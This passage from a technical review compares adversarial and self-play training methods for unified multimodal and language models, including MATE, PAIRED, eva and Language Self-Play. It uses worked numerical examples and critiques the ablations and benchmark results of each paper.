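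Su and colleagues argue in the appendix that the new pictures are realistic because they lie on the "decodable image manifold", the set of images the decoder can produce. But every decoder output belongs to that set by definition, so belonging to it doesn't show that a picture is realistic. They also report that when the perturber was too strong, the decoder's pictures drifted away from realistic images and training on them made the model worse.

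## MATE: two branches of one model challenge each other

UniGame trains only the understanding branch, and Su and colleagues had to add a perturber to challenge it. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) introduces MATE, which removes the perturber and trains both branches. One branch turns images into descriptions and the other turns descriptions into images, so the ordinary output of either branch can test the other. MATE collects several such outputs and trains on the one that the other branch handles worst.

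### One photograph through a full cycle

Take a photograph of a blue chair to the left of a closed red umbrella. In the first epoch (one pass through the training sources), the understanding branch is the challenger and the generator is the learner:

1. The understanding branch writes four descriptions of the photograph.
2. UnifiedReward, a separate reward model that stays frozen, scores how well each description matches the photograph. MATE admits descriptions that score above 0.5 out of 1. If none does, it admits only the best one.
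3. The generator draws eight images from each admitted description.
4. Each image earns a reward for matching the description, plus a small bonus for resembling the photograph.
5. MATE selects the description with the lowest average reward and trains the generator on its eight images, using GRPO.

With some invented scores, the selection might look like this:

| Description | Match with photograph | Generator's average reward | Result |
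|---|---|---|---|
| A chair and an umbrella | 0.70 | 0.98 | Admitted |
| A blue chair and a red umbrella | 0.92 | 0.83 | Admitted |
| A blue chair to the left of a closed red umbrella | 0.96 | 0.64 | Selected |
| A red chair and a blue umbrella | 0.30 | – | Rejected |

In the second epoch, the branches swap roles. The selected description is now the source, and the generator draws four new images from it. UnifiedReward checks each image against the description, and the understanding branch describes each image that passes eight times. Suppose one image shows the umbrella half hidden behind the chair, and the understanding branch repeatedly describes the umbrella as a walking stick. That image gets the lowest average reward, so the understanding branch trains on its eight descriptions of it. The image then becomes a source for the third epoch, when the understanding branch writes four new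 descriptions of it.

Other chains start from a text instead of a photograph, so both branches train in every epoch. Zhou and colleagues call this "self-play in data space". They argue that a fixed set of sources stops being challenging once the model can handle everything those sources can produce.

MATE compares each output only with its immediate source, so the content can drift. Over several epochs, the chair might become a stool and then a small table without any single step failing the check. This drift is less harmful than a wrong stored answer in UniGame because MATE scores the generator mainly against the description it received, so a picture of a blue stool is a correct response to "a blue stool", whatever the original photograph showed.

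The fallback in step 2 is more worrying. MATE selects the descriptions that the generator draws worst, and in the next epoch the generator draws the candidate images from them. If all four images fail the check, MATE uses the best of them anyway. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

### The objective, and whether the game is zero-sum

When the generator is the learner, its reward for an image $\hat{I}$ is

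$$r = R(\hat{I}, p) + 0.1\, C(\hat{I}, I)$$

where $p$ is the description, $I$ is the source image, $R$ is UnifiedReward's score and $C$ is the similarity between the two images according to SigLIP, another frozen model. An image with a match of 0.75 and a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.83. If $V(I)$ is the set of admissible descriptions and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, selection and training together approximate

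$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{p \in V(I)} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{I}}\,[\,r\,].$$

This is a minimax objective written in terms of reward instead of loss. The inner search is crude because it considers at most four descriptions. The understanding branch has the same objective with images and texts swapped.

Only MATE's selection rule is adversarial, which makes the method closer to online hard example mining than to a GAN. The branches are not in a zero-sum game, because the understanding branch gets no reward for writing descriptions that are difficult for the generator, and its own training rewards accurate ones. Since no challenger is trained to find the learner's weaknesses, none can become too strong for the learner or learn to produce invalid inputs, but MATE can only select from the examples the branches happen to produce.

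Selecting the lowest average also fits awkwardly with GRPO, which learns from differences between attempts. Suppose all eight images fail completely, with a match score of 0, but four earn a similarity bonus of 0.060 and four earn 0.064. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the images had been perfect. MATE skips a group only if its standard deviation is below one millionth, so it would train on this group.

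### Results on Janus-Pro-1B

Zhou and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B for five epochs, starting with 5,000 texts and 5,000 images. Each source can require four candidates and 32 attempts per epoch, for a total of as many as 1.8 million generated outputs. Training took about 29 hours on six Nvidia B200 GPUs.

They compared MATE with their own versions of two cooperative methods, in which the branches help to score each other's work. *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SUDER, which scores a description by how likely the model is to generate the original image from it, and a generated image by how likely the model is to produce the original prompt from it. *UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) instead used prompts with known answers, such as "a photo of three vases". The model draws the image, answers a question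 about it, and earns a reward if the answer matches the prompt. But it also earns the reward if it draws two vases and miscounts them as three.

| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Understanding (average of nine benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 74.4 | 82.1 | 56.9 |
| With UniRL | 75.2 | 82.1 | 55.7 |
| With SUDER | 74.3 | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| With MATE | 76.8 | 83.8 | 57.6 |

GenEval and DPG-Bench both test how well generated images follow their prompts. About four fifths of MATE's GenEval gain came from two of the six categories: drawing two objects (84.1 to 87.9) and giving each object the right colour (56.0 to 64.0). The counting score barely changed. The gain in understanding was small, and more than two thirds of it came from two of the nine benchmarks.

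The baselines may be weaker than the published methods. Hong and colleagues reported that SUDER gained 5% on GenEval with Janus-Pro-7B, but it gained nothing in Zhou and colleagues' 1B version. SUDER may work worse on small models, or the new implementation may be missing something.

It is also unclear whether the baselines used the same judge. Zhou and colleagues say that all the methods shared scoring functions, but also that they followed the published procedures. SUDER's procedure uses the model's own likelihoods. UnifiedReward is a 7-billion-parameter model, much larger than the one being trained. If SUDER didn't use it, part of MATE's lead may come from a better judge.

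In another test, each model repeatedly described an image and redrew it from the description. After eight rounds, the image's similarity to the original was 0.824 with MATE, 0.779 with the untrained model, 0.758 with UniRL and 0.745 with SUDER. MATE's higher score would be expected if its branches had become more consistent, but the test used only 32 images and measured similarity with SigLIP, which also supplied part of MATE's training reward.

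### How much does adversarial selection contribute?

The ablations help to separate adversarial selection from the effect of training on more self-generated data. Generation here is the average of GenEval and DPG-Bench:

| Version | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B | 56.9 | 78.3 |
| Full MATE | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Fixed sources, hardest candidate | 57.6–57.8 | 79.9 |
| Fixed sources, easiest candidate | 57.6–57.8 | 79.5 |
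| No admission check | 57.3 | 79.3 |
| No similarity bonus | 57.5 | 80.5 |
| Training on all admitted candidates | 57.5 | 80.6 |

The most useful control, the easiest-candidate version, samples candidates and scores attempts as MATE does but trains on the candidate the learner handles best. It still achieved 1.2 points of MATE's 2.0-point gain in generation and all of its gain in understanding. Choosing the hardest candidate added 0.4 points to generation, and letting the sources evolve added another 0.4. Each figure comes from a single training run, so Zhou and colleagues call these differences suggestive rather than conclusive.

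Training on every admitted candidate worked at least as well as training on only the hardest. This suggests that the hardest candidate doesn't need to be singled out, as long as it is in the training batch. However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because training on every admitted candidate uses up to four times as many groups of attempts.

The experiments lack a control that selects a candidate at random and one that trains Janus-Pro on the original texts and images with UnifiedReward but no challenges. The second would show how much of the first 1.2 points comes from the judge alone.

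Zhou and colleagues also ran MATE on two separate networks instead of two branches of one model. Generation improved by 2.1 points, but understanding fell by 0.9. Shared parameters may therefore help each branch benefit from the other's training, although the networks also differed from Janus-Pro in size and design.

### A cooperative alternative: Ask, Solve, Generate

Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Solve, Generate*, trained unified models on 10,000 unlabelled images without an external reward model. They froze the original model and added three sets of low-rank adapters: a proposer that writes questions about images, a solver that answers them, and a generator that produces images.

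The solver answers each question seven times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and earns a reward for agreeing with its most common answer. The proposer earns more for questions that cause moderate disagreement. The measure of disagreement is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of attempts that gave answer $c$. If five answers are "three" and two are "four", $H$ is about 0.60. If all seven agree, it is zero.

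Unanimous answers can still be wrong, and this can't be detected from $H$. Thawkar and colleagues therefore also reward the proposer for questions that make the solver uncertain about individual tokens as it writes. In their tests, $H$ was close to zero both when the solver was consistently right and when it was consistently wrong, but token uncertainty was substantially higher when it was wrong.

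To train the generator, the solver writes a caption for a real photograph and the generator draws an image from it. The solver then answers the same questions about both pictures. Most of the generator's reward depends on whether the answers match.

MATE raised GenEval scores by 3 points on each of BLIP3o-8B, BAGEL and VARGPT-v1.1, which generate images in three different ways, and raised scores on six understanding benchmarks by 1.9 to 3.6 points. *Prism* (2026), a newer non-adversarial method, also reports gains in both understanding and generation on BAGEL. It separately assesses the reliability of the text and images in a model's output, then builds training targets from the results.

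Ask, Solve, Generate is closer to MATE than the word "cooperative" suggests. Its proposer also looks for difficult questions, and the proposer's prompt even describes it as adversarial. The main difference is that MATE judges success with an external reward model, while Ask, Solve, Generate relies on the model's agreement with itself.

### Do the experiments favour either approach?

Zhou and colleagues argue that a cooperative loop tends to reinforce what the model already does well, while adversarial selection trains the model on its weaknesses. Self-consistency rewards carry a similar risk of reinforcing existing behavior, because a majority vote can reward a mistake that most of the answers share.

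This can happen in text-only models. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer was wrong much more often on harder questions. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the majority answer of a small model trained on competition mathematics was almost always wrong. The model's answers became nearly unanimous during training, while its accuracy fell to zero. But wrong votes don't always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies when majority votes can replace verified answers, and whether the votes' errors share a common direction across a batch. Errors that don't share a direction may partly cancel out.

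Thawkar and colleagues' results also count against the strongest version of Zhou and colleagues' argument. On BLIP3o, the largest gains were in two weak areas: counting rose from 63% to 71%, and drawing two objects rose from 85% to 93%. But on VARGPT, the worst category, object positions, rose only from 13% to 15%.

The token-uncertainty signal could make the problem worse, because it directs the proposer towards questions that the solver consistently gets wrong, and the solver then earns a reward for repeating the wrong answer. But BLIP3o's score on MMMU rose from 50.6 to 52.8 with the signal and only to 51.0 without it, so the majority answer was probably right often enough for the signal to help.

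An adversarial loop may select its own labelling errors, which in MATE would be mistakes by UnifiedReward. Suppose UnifiedReward wrongly gives very low scores to good attempts on 10% of candidates. If these mistakes are independent and MATE picks the lowest-scoring of four candidates, it will select a misjudged one 34% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. The admission check would not prevent this, because the candidate itself may be valid.

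The check seems to matter for invalid candidates, since removing it lowered MATE's generation score by one point. This is consistent with the objection, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure how many of the selected challenges involved scoring errors.

The experiments don't show which approach is better. No one has compared MATE directly with *Ask, Solve, Generate*. Their GenEval gains are similar (2.4 and 3 points), but they come from different models, judges and training methods. The closest comparison is between the hardest and easiest candidates within MATE, where the difference was only 0.4 points in single runs.

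The two papers also report different results from reusing generated images. MATE did slightly better when its own outputs replaced the original sources. When Thawkar and colleagues trained only on self-generated images, the GenEval gain fell from 3 points to 1 on both BLIP3o and BAGEL. The difference may be due to MATE's external judge, which can reject bad images that the model itself would accept.

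## eva and Language Self-Play: a model writes its own instruction prompts

MATE's challenges stay tied to a source image or description. A language model that writes its own instructions has no such constraint, so it can write instructions that nobody could carry out. Most instructions also have no single correct answer, so the training signal has to come from a reward model. Two systems, eva (2024) and Language Self-Play (2025), handle these problems differently. The approach in eva comes from research on agents in mazes, where challengers had already learned to set impossible tasks.

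### Why challengers set impossible tasks

If a challenger that designs mazes is rewarded more the worse the learner does, its best maze walls off the goal completely. The learner then scores zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing. The equivalent for a language model would be an impossible instruction such as "Give the last digit of pi".

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) saw this happen in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their minimax challenger built mazes with unreachable goals. In another test, a challenger pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the researchers raised the limit on the challenger's strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the challenger was as strong as the robot, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there.

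### Minimax regret

Regret measures how much better the learner could have done. If $U(\pi, c)$ is the score of policy $\pi$ on challenge $c$, and $\pi^*_c$ is the best policy for that challenge, then

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, c) = U(\pi^*_c, c) - U(\pi, c).$$

A minimax-regret learner makes the largest such gap as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{c} \; \text{Regret}(\pi, c).$$

A maze with a walled-in goal has zero regret because even the best policy scores zero on it, and a maze the learner has mastered also has zero regret. A challenger that maximises regret is therefore not rewarded for building either.

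Dennis and colleagues' appendix includes a small example that shows how much the choice of objective matters:

| | Score on challenge 1 | Score on challenge 2 | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No policy can succeed at challenge 2. A learner that maximises its worst score will choose policy A, which fails at everything, to avoid losing one point on that challenge. A learner that uses minimax regret will choose policy B.

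Dennis and colleagues proved a more general version of this. Suppose every score is clearly a success or a failure, and the gap between the two classes is larger than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds on every solvable challenge, then minimax regret selects such a policy, because failing a solvable challenge gives a regret at least as large as the gap, and a policy that never fails one always has a smaller regret.

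Maximising the average score offers no such guarantee. For example, one policy might score 75 on all five challenges, while five other policies each score 100 on four challenges and 0 on the remaining one. Each of those five has a higher average, 80, but its worst regret is 100, compared with 25 for the first policy.

### PAIRED

Computing regret exactly requires the best policy for each challenge, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, substitutes a second agent, the antagonist. The challenger builds a maze, the learner and the antagonist each attempt it several times, and the challenger's reward is

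$$\text{estimated regret} = \text{antagonist's best score} - \text{learner's average score}.$$

An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ of $T$ allowed steps scores $1 - 0.9M/T$, and one that never reaches it scores zero. With a limit of 250 steps, and the same result on every attempt, the challenger's reward works out as follows:

| Maze | Antagonist | Learner | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
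| Both solve it in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 50 steps | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Only the antagonist solves it, in 200 steps | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| The goal is walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PAIRED's challenger gets the highest reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the learner can't. Alice's reward in Sukhbaatar and colleagues' asymmetric self-play has the same effect, but Alice can only set tasks within an existing environment, while PAIRED's challenger builds new environments.

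PAIRED did better than the other methods on difficult, human-designed mazes that none of the agents had seen in training. In one called Labyrinth, its learners succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for learners trained against a minimax challenger and none for those trained on random mazes. In another, called Maze, PAIRED's learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each percentage comes from only 50 trials.

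The accuracy of the regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If neither agent can solve a maze, its estimated regret is zero, even if the maze is solvable, and the challenger gets no information about how to improve. In one version, the challenger could fill the whole grid with walls, and its learners mastered mazes with solutions about 2 steps long. When it could place at most 50 walls, they mastered mazes with solutions about 15 steps long. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the first challenger began by building mostly impossible mazes, so both agents failed and the challenger couldn't learn from the results.

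They also proved that the learner minimises its worst-case regret if all three networks reach an equilibrium in which the challenger and antagonist, acting together, couldn't do better against it, but training may never reach such an equilibrium.

The fixed antagonist seems to matter in practice. Dennis and colleagues trained two agents without assigning them roles, and estimated regret as the better agent's score minus the average of the two. This worked worse than PAIRED but better than the minimax challenger or random mazes.

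### High regret that training can't reduce

Selecting tasks by regret excludes impossible ones, but the learner can't necessarily improve on a task with high regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of two mazes, each with a corridor that ends in a junction. The goal is on the left in one maze and on the right in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way.

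The best policy for either maze scores 1. A learner that can't tell them apart has to guess, so it averages 0 and has a regret of 1, which training can't lower. If success in ordinary mazes is worth only 0.9, regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9. The challenger will therefore keep presenting the two indistinguishable mazes, and the learner will stay bad at ordinary mazes it could have learned to solve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Their remedy, ReMiDi, holds the learner's behaviour fixed in the highest-regret mazes and then repeats the game on the rest.

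Instructions can have the same problem. The best response to "Recommend a film I'd enjoy" depends on facts about the user that the prompt leaves out. A model could keep getting very uneven scores on it without having anything to learn.

### How eva chooses and rewrites prompts

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, adapted minimax regret to language models. They replaced the antagonist with a cheaper comparison, between the learner's own best and worst answers. The main version of eva starts with 10,000 prompts, mostly written by people, and works in rounds:

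1. The learner writes six answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model, ArmoRM-8B, scores every answer.
3. eva calculates the gap between the highest and lowest score for each prompt.
4. It samples a quarter of the prompts, with probability proportional to the gap.
5. A language model rewrites each sampled prompt four times in succession.
6. eva assembles a new training set, 80% from the rewritten prompts and 20% from the originals.
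7. The learner answers the new prompts and trains on its best and worst answer to each.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.

In symbols, the gap for prompt $x$ is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \max_i r(x, y_i) - \min_i r(x, y_i)$$

where $r(x, y_i)$ is the reward for answer $y_i$. Suppose the lowest and highest rewards on one prompt are 0.2 and 0.9, a gap of 0.7. On another they are 0.10 and 0.12, a gap of 0.02. The first prompt is 35 times as likely to be in the sample. This is reasonable, because the learner can already write a good answer to it but doesn't do so reliably. On the second, its best answer is hardly better than its worst, so DPO has little to work with.

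However, the gap can be a poor estimate of regret. Suppose the best possible answer to either prompt would earn 0.95, and the learner averages 0.55 on the first and 0.11 on the second. Its true regret is 0.40 on the first and 0.84 on the second, so the gap ranks them in the wrong order. eva favours prompts on which the learner is inconsistent, which may be better for learning. But the worst-case guarantee of minimax regret doesn't apply, because the gap doesn't distinguish a sound prompt that is currently too hard from an impossible one. Rewards based on pass rate have the same limitation.

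### The rewriting model

The rewriting instructions tell the model to make a prompt more demanding, such as by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, or to create a new prompt inspired by the old one. The result must be reasonable and answerable by humans. In one published example, the original prompt asks for a distributed transaction manager in C#. By the second rewrite, the prompt also asks for unit tests. The fourth rewrite instead asks for a flowchart and Java code for managing cloud services.

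Ye and colleagues don't specify which model rewrote the prompts for the main results, though they name two defaults, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-2-9B-it. The learner was Gemma-2-9B-it. If it also rewrote the prompts, then eva shows a model writing its own challenges. If Gemini rewrote them, a much stronger model supplied part of the training data.

In either case, eva doesn't train the challenger. The selection rule changes which prompts the rewriter receives, but no gradient update trains the rewriter to write prompts with larger gaps. Ye and colleagues avoided direct gradient ascent on regret because it can make training unstable, and they left a trainable challenger to future work. An untrained challenger also can't learn to exploit the reward model. But the main version of eva adds rewritten prompts to the training set without measuring their gaps, so it relies on each one being as useful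 as its parent.

### The prioritized generative buffer

A second version of eva rewrites prompts after every training step instead of once per round, so that the gaps reflect the current learner. It keeps the new prompts in a buffer modelled on prioritized experience replay, and measures the gap between the best answer and the average instead of the worst. Training has three phases:

1. **Warm-up.** The learner trains on batches of eight original prompts. After each batch, eva takes the four with the largest gaps, writes four new versions of each, and stores the 16 results. This continues until the buffer holds 3,200 prompts.
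2. **Mix-up.** Half of each batch now comes from the buffer, weighted by gap, and half from the original prompts at random. eva keeps rewriting the four most informative prompts in the batch. The new versions replace the prompts the learner has just used, along with the oldest ones in the buffer.
3. **Bootstrap.** When the original prompts run out, every batch comes entirely from the buffer. eva writes two new versions of each of the top four prompts, so eight new prompts replace the eight just used.

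At 16 prompts per batch, the warm-up should take 200 batches, although the appendix gives 400. It also isn't clear how eva weights a new prompt that the learner hasn't answered yet. Eva would have to sample answers in advance or use the parent prompt's gap.

Unlike the replay method it is modeled on, this buffer drops each prompt after one use, and only prompts rewritten from it can return. That avoids stale scores, but unlike BAPO, the buffer can't retest the learner on an old failure.

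Ye and colleagues tested this version with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Their measure was Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which GPT-4 judges the model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model:

| Training | Total prompts | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, human prompts | 10,000 | 52.6% |
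| RLOO with eva | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| RLOO with eva | 20,000 | 60.5% |
| RLOO with eva | 30,000 | 62.4% |
| RLOO, human prompts | 60,000 | 62.7% |

All the eva runs started from the same 10,000 prompts. Training with eva on 30,000 prompts in total nearly matched training on 60,000 prompts from the original dataset. This is the best evidence that rewriting prompts can substitute for collecting more.

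### How much does the selection rule contribute?

The experiments with DPO help to separate the effect of choosing prompts from the effect of rewriting them. All the runs below the first two rows start from the DPO model and add one more round of training:

| Second round of training | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|
| None, before DPO | 41.3% |
| None, after DPO | 51.6% |
| New human prompts | 59.8% |
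| Selection by gap, no rewriting | 55.3% |
| Rewriting, prompts chosen uniformly | 57.5% |
| Rewriting, high average reward favoured | 58.5% |
| Rewriting, low average reward favoured | 56.7% |
| Rewriting, high reward variance favoured | 54.8% |
| Rewriting, small gap favoured | 52.3% |
| Rewriting, large gap favoured (eva) | 60.1% |

eva gained 8.5 points over the DPO model, but rewriting a uniform sample gained 5.9. So about 70% of the improvement needed no regret estimate at all. The other 2.6 points may come from the selection rule, but with 500 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and each figure seems to come from a single run. The choice of rewriting instructions mattered at least as much. With gap-based selection in every case, four sets of instructions produced win rates from 57.2% to 60.6%.

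eva's 0.3-point lead over new human prompts is too small to mean anything by itself. With three other training methods, eva led by between 1.2 and 6.1 points, which is more convincing. The advantage may not last, however. After three rounds of 10,000 prompts, eva reached 62.2% and human prompts reached 61.2%. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the gains diminish over successive rounds, possibly because the reward model becomes less reliable as the prompts move away from the data it knows.

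The poor result for variance is surprising, because variance and the gap are closely related. With six answers, the variance lies between a twelfth and a quarter of the squared gap, so weighting by variance is roughly like weighting by the squared gap. In the earlier example, the prompt with a gap of 0.7 would be at least 400 times as likely to be chosen as the one with a gap of 0.02, instead of 35 times. Variance may have done worse because it concentrated training on too few prompts. Ye and colleagues instead point out that variance can miss differences in reward range, and report that the two measures are only weakly correlated.

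The rewritten prompts also grew more complex, with Gemini's ratings rising from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale over three rounds. The eva paper takes this as evidence of a curriculum. But the instructions were to write harder prompts, so complexity would probably have risen whichever prompts eva selected.

### The inverse gap is not "hardest first"

When Ye and colleagues inverted their rule to favour small gaps, the win rate was 52.3%, barely above the DPO model's 51.6%. They take this as evidence against training on the highest-loss examples and connect it to Mindermann and colleagues' finding that such examples are often unlearnable.

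The experiment doesn't test that idea. A small gap means that the learner's answers all earn similar rewards, which happens when they are all bad but also when they are all good. Adding an easy prompt to the earlier two makes this clear. For simplicity, each prompt here has just two answers:

| Prompt | Rewards | Share if large gaps favoured | Share if low rewards favoured | Share if small gaps favoured |
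|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 0.20, 0.90 | 96% | 15% | 1% |
| Hard | 0.10, 0.12 | 3% | 76% | 33% |
| Easy | 0.96, 0.97 | 1% | 9% | 66% |

The inverse gap gives the easiest prompt the largest share. The 52.3% result shows that prompts with nearly equal answers make poor training data for DPO, which learns from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one.

The run that favoured prompts with low average rewards is much closer to a test of "hardest first". It reached 56.7%, slightly below uniform selection (57.5%) and favouring high rewards (58.5%). These differences are within the noise, so they are weak evidence against choosing the hardest prompts. Average reward is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a reward model may systematically score some kinds of request, such as code, lower even when the answers are good.

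### Smaller gains on AlpacaEval

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, eva raised the DPO model's score only from 55.01% to 55.35%. New human prompts raised it slightly more, to 55.74%.

These figures are adjusted for length, because judges tend to prefer longer answers. Without the adjustment, eva's gain on AlpacaEval was much larger, from 51.68% to 55.53%. On Arena-Hard, the average answer length rose from 651 to 733 after eva training, so part of the 8.5-point gain may also reflect longer answers. Length probably doesn't explain eva's advantage over other prompts, since the model trained on new human prompts wrote answers almost as long (718). Arena-Hard's requests are also harder, and eva's rewritten prompts may resemble them more.

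The improvement didn't extend to standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With eva training, the DPO model's score went from 24.6% to 24.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 52.6% to 53.0% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

### Dependence on the reward model

eva uses the reward model twice, first to choose prompts and then to decide which answers the learner should imitate. An error can therefore be selected and then learned. If the reward model gives 0.9 to a confident mistake and 0.2 to a correct answer, the prompt has a large gap, and DPO makes the mistake more likely.

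Judges can also create a score gap between answers that don't really differ. Ye and colleagues print two answers, with essentially the same code, to a programming question that asks for the median of two sorted lists in linear time without extra memory. GPT-4, the judge for their benchmarks, gave one answer 10 out of 10 and the other 8. Its stated reason was that the second answer should have called the task impossible, but the task is possible. If a reward model made this kind of error in training, eva would treat the prompt as informative.

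Replacing ArmoRM-8B with a better, 27-billion-parameter reward model raised the AlpacaEval score slightly, from 55.35% to 56.12%, and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged, at 60.3%. This comparison can't show whether the gain came from choosing better prompts or just from ranking the answers better.

### Language Self-Play

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, went further by removing the starting prompts and training the challenger. A single model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays both roles. Given a special instruction to write a test input, it acts as the challenger. Given only the resulting query, it acts as the learner. The objective is

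$$\min_{\pi_{\text{Ch}}} \max_{\pi_{\text{L}}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, a)]$$

where the challenger $\pi_{\text{Ch}}$ writes the query $q$, the learner $\pi_{\text{L}}$ writes the answer $a$, and a reward model supplies $R$. This is a true minimax objective, with no regret term.

At each step, the challenger writes several queries and the learner answers each one several times. Let $V(q)$ be the average reward for query $q$ and $\bar{V}$ the average over all the queries. The advantages are

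$$A_{\text{L}} = R(q, a) - V(q), \qquad A_{\text{Ch}} = \bar{V} - V(q).$$

Suppose the answers to one query earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.7, and the answers to another earn 0.3 and 0.1. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so $\bar{V}$ is 0.5. The better answer to each query has an advantage of +0.1 and the worse one −0.1. For the challenger, the first query has an advantage of −0.3 and the second +0.3, so training makes queries like the second more likely. The algorithm adds the two roles' losses and takes one gradient step on the shared weights.

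### Safeguards against nonsense

With this objective alone, the challenger is rewarded for writing prompts the solver can't answer, just as a maze generator can be rewarded for walling in the goal. Kuba and colleagues added three safeguards.

The first is the challenger's instruction, which requires a valid input for the task and forbids requests for actions that a language model can't perform. But the reward doesn't measure whether the challenger follows it.

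The second is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model. For a query $q$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{Ch}}(q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. Random characters are extremely unlikely under that copy, so a challenger that started to produce them would incur a large penalty. This protects against gibberish but not against impossible requests, since a fluent one may be quite likely under the frozen copy.

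The printed examples suggest that the queries did drift this way. After 500 steps, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language, combining Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters. The learner's response described the submarine as "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still gave a design. It put the pressure at 100 metres at about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times.

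In some runs with an older reward model, the learner answered most queries in Python code, even when that was clearly unhelpful, because the reward model scored such answers highly.

The third safeguard is a quality score that the frozen copy assigns to each exchange, from 0 to 7. Two of the points are for a clear, well-specified query and five are for a helpful, understandable answer. Both roles receive this score on top of their ordinary reward, so the challenger's reward becomes $-V(q) + V_Q(q)$, where $V_Q$ is the average quality score. Some invented scores show the effect, with the reward model also scoring from 0 to 7:

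| Query | Reward model | Quality score | Challenger's reward without quality | Challenger's reward with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Hard but answerable | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Clear but impossible | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quality score makes hard but answerable queries earn the highest reward, which would otherwise go to gibberish. The game is also no longer zero-sum, because both roles gain from a good exchange. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely", a claim about stability rather than continued improvement.

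Most of this safeguard's quality score depends on the answer, which the reward model also scores, so the challenger gets the most reward when the frozen copy rates an answer highly and the reward model rates it poorly. The hard query gets the highest reward in the table only because the two scores differ by 3. This disagreement may mean that the question is difficult and the learner wrote a plausible but flawed answer, but it may just as well mean that one of the two models scored the query inaccurately. The scale of the reward model's scores also matters, because the score that varies more has more influence on the challenger's reward.

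### Results of Language Self-Play

Kuba and colleagues compared two versions of their method with GRPO training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. LSP-Zero is the zero-sum version, and LSP adds the quality score. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions against those of the original Llama model:

| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate when training starts from the GRPO model |
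|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca data | 40.9% | – |
| LSP-Zero | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| LSP | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Kuba and colleagues count ties separately and assume that the original model would win, tie and lose equally often against itself, so a win rate of 40% is above the reference point of about 33%. But the win rate alone doesn't show how often the trained model lost. If training made ties rarer, wins and losses could both have risen.

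Starting from the original model, self-play used no training prompts and did about as well as GRPO. The three scores are within a point of each other, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for 805 questions. This is useful if prompts are scarce, but "data-free" applies only to the prompts. The method still needs an instruction-tuned model to start from and a good reward model. With the older reward model, rewards rose during training but AlpacaEval scores didn't, regardless of the method.

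Starting from the GRPO model, LSP gained another 2.2 points, while LSP-Zero lost 0.9. The quality score therefore seems to matter more in a second stage of training. But most of LSP's gain came from a small part of the benchmark, the 80 conversational Vicuna questions, where its win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. That is 14 extra wins, which would account for about 1.7 of the 2.2 points if every question counts equally. GRPO had left the model weak on those questions, and self-play may have fixed this because the challenger tends to write similar open-ended queries.

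LSP made the model worse on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues think the challenger's queries were too structured to prepare the model for the way people usually write, and they call for more diverse queries.

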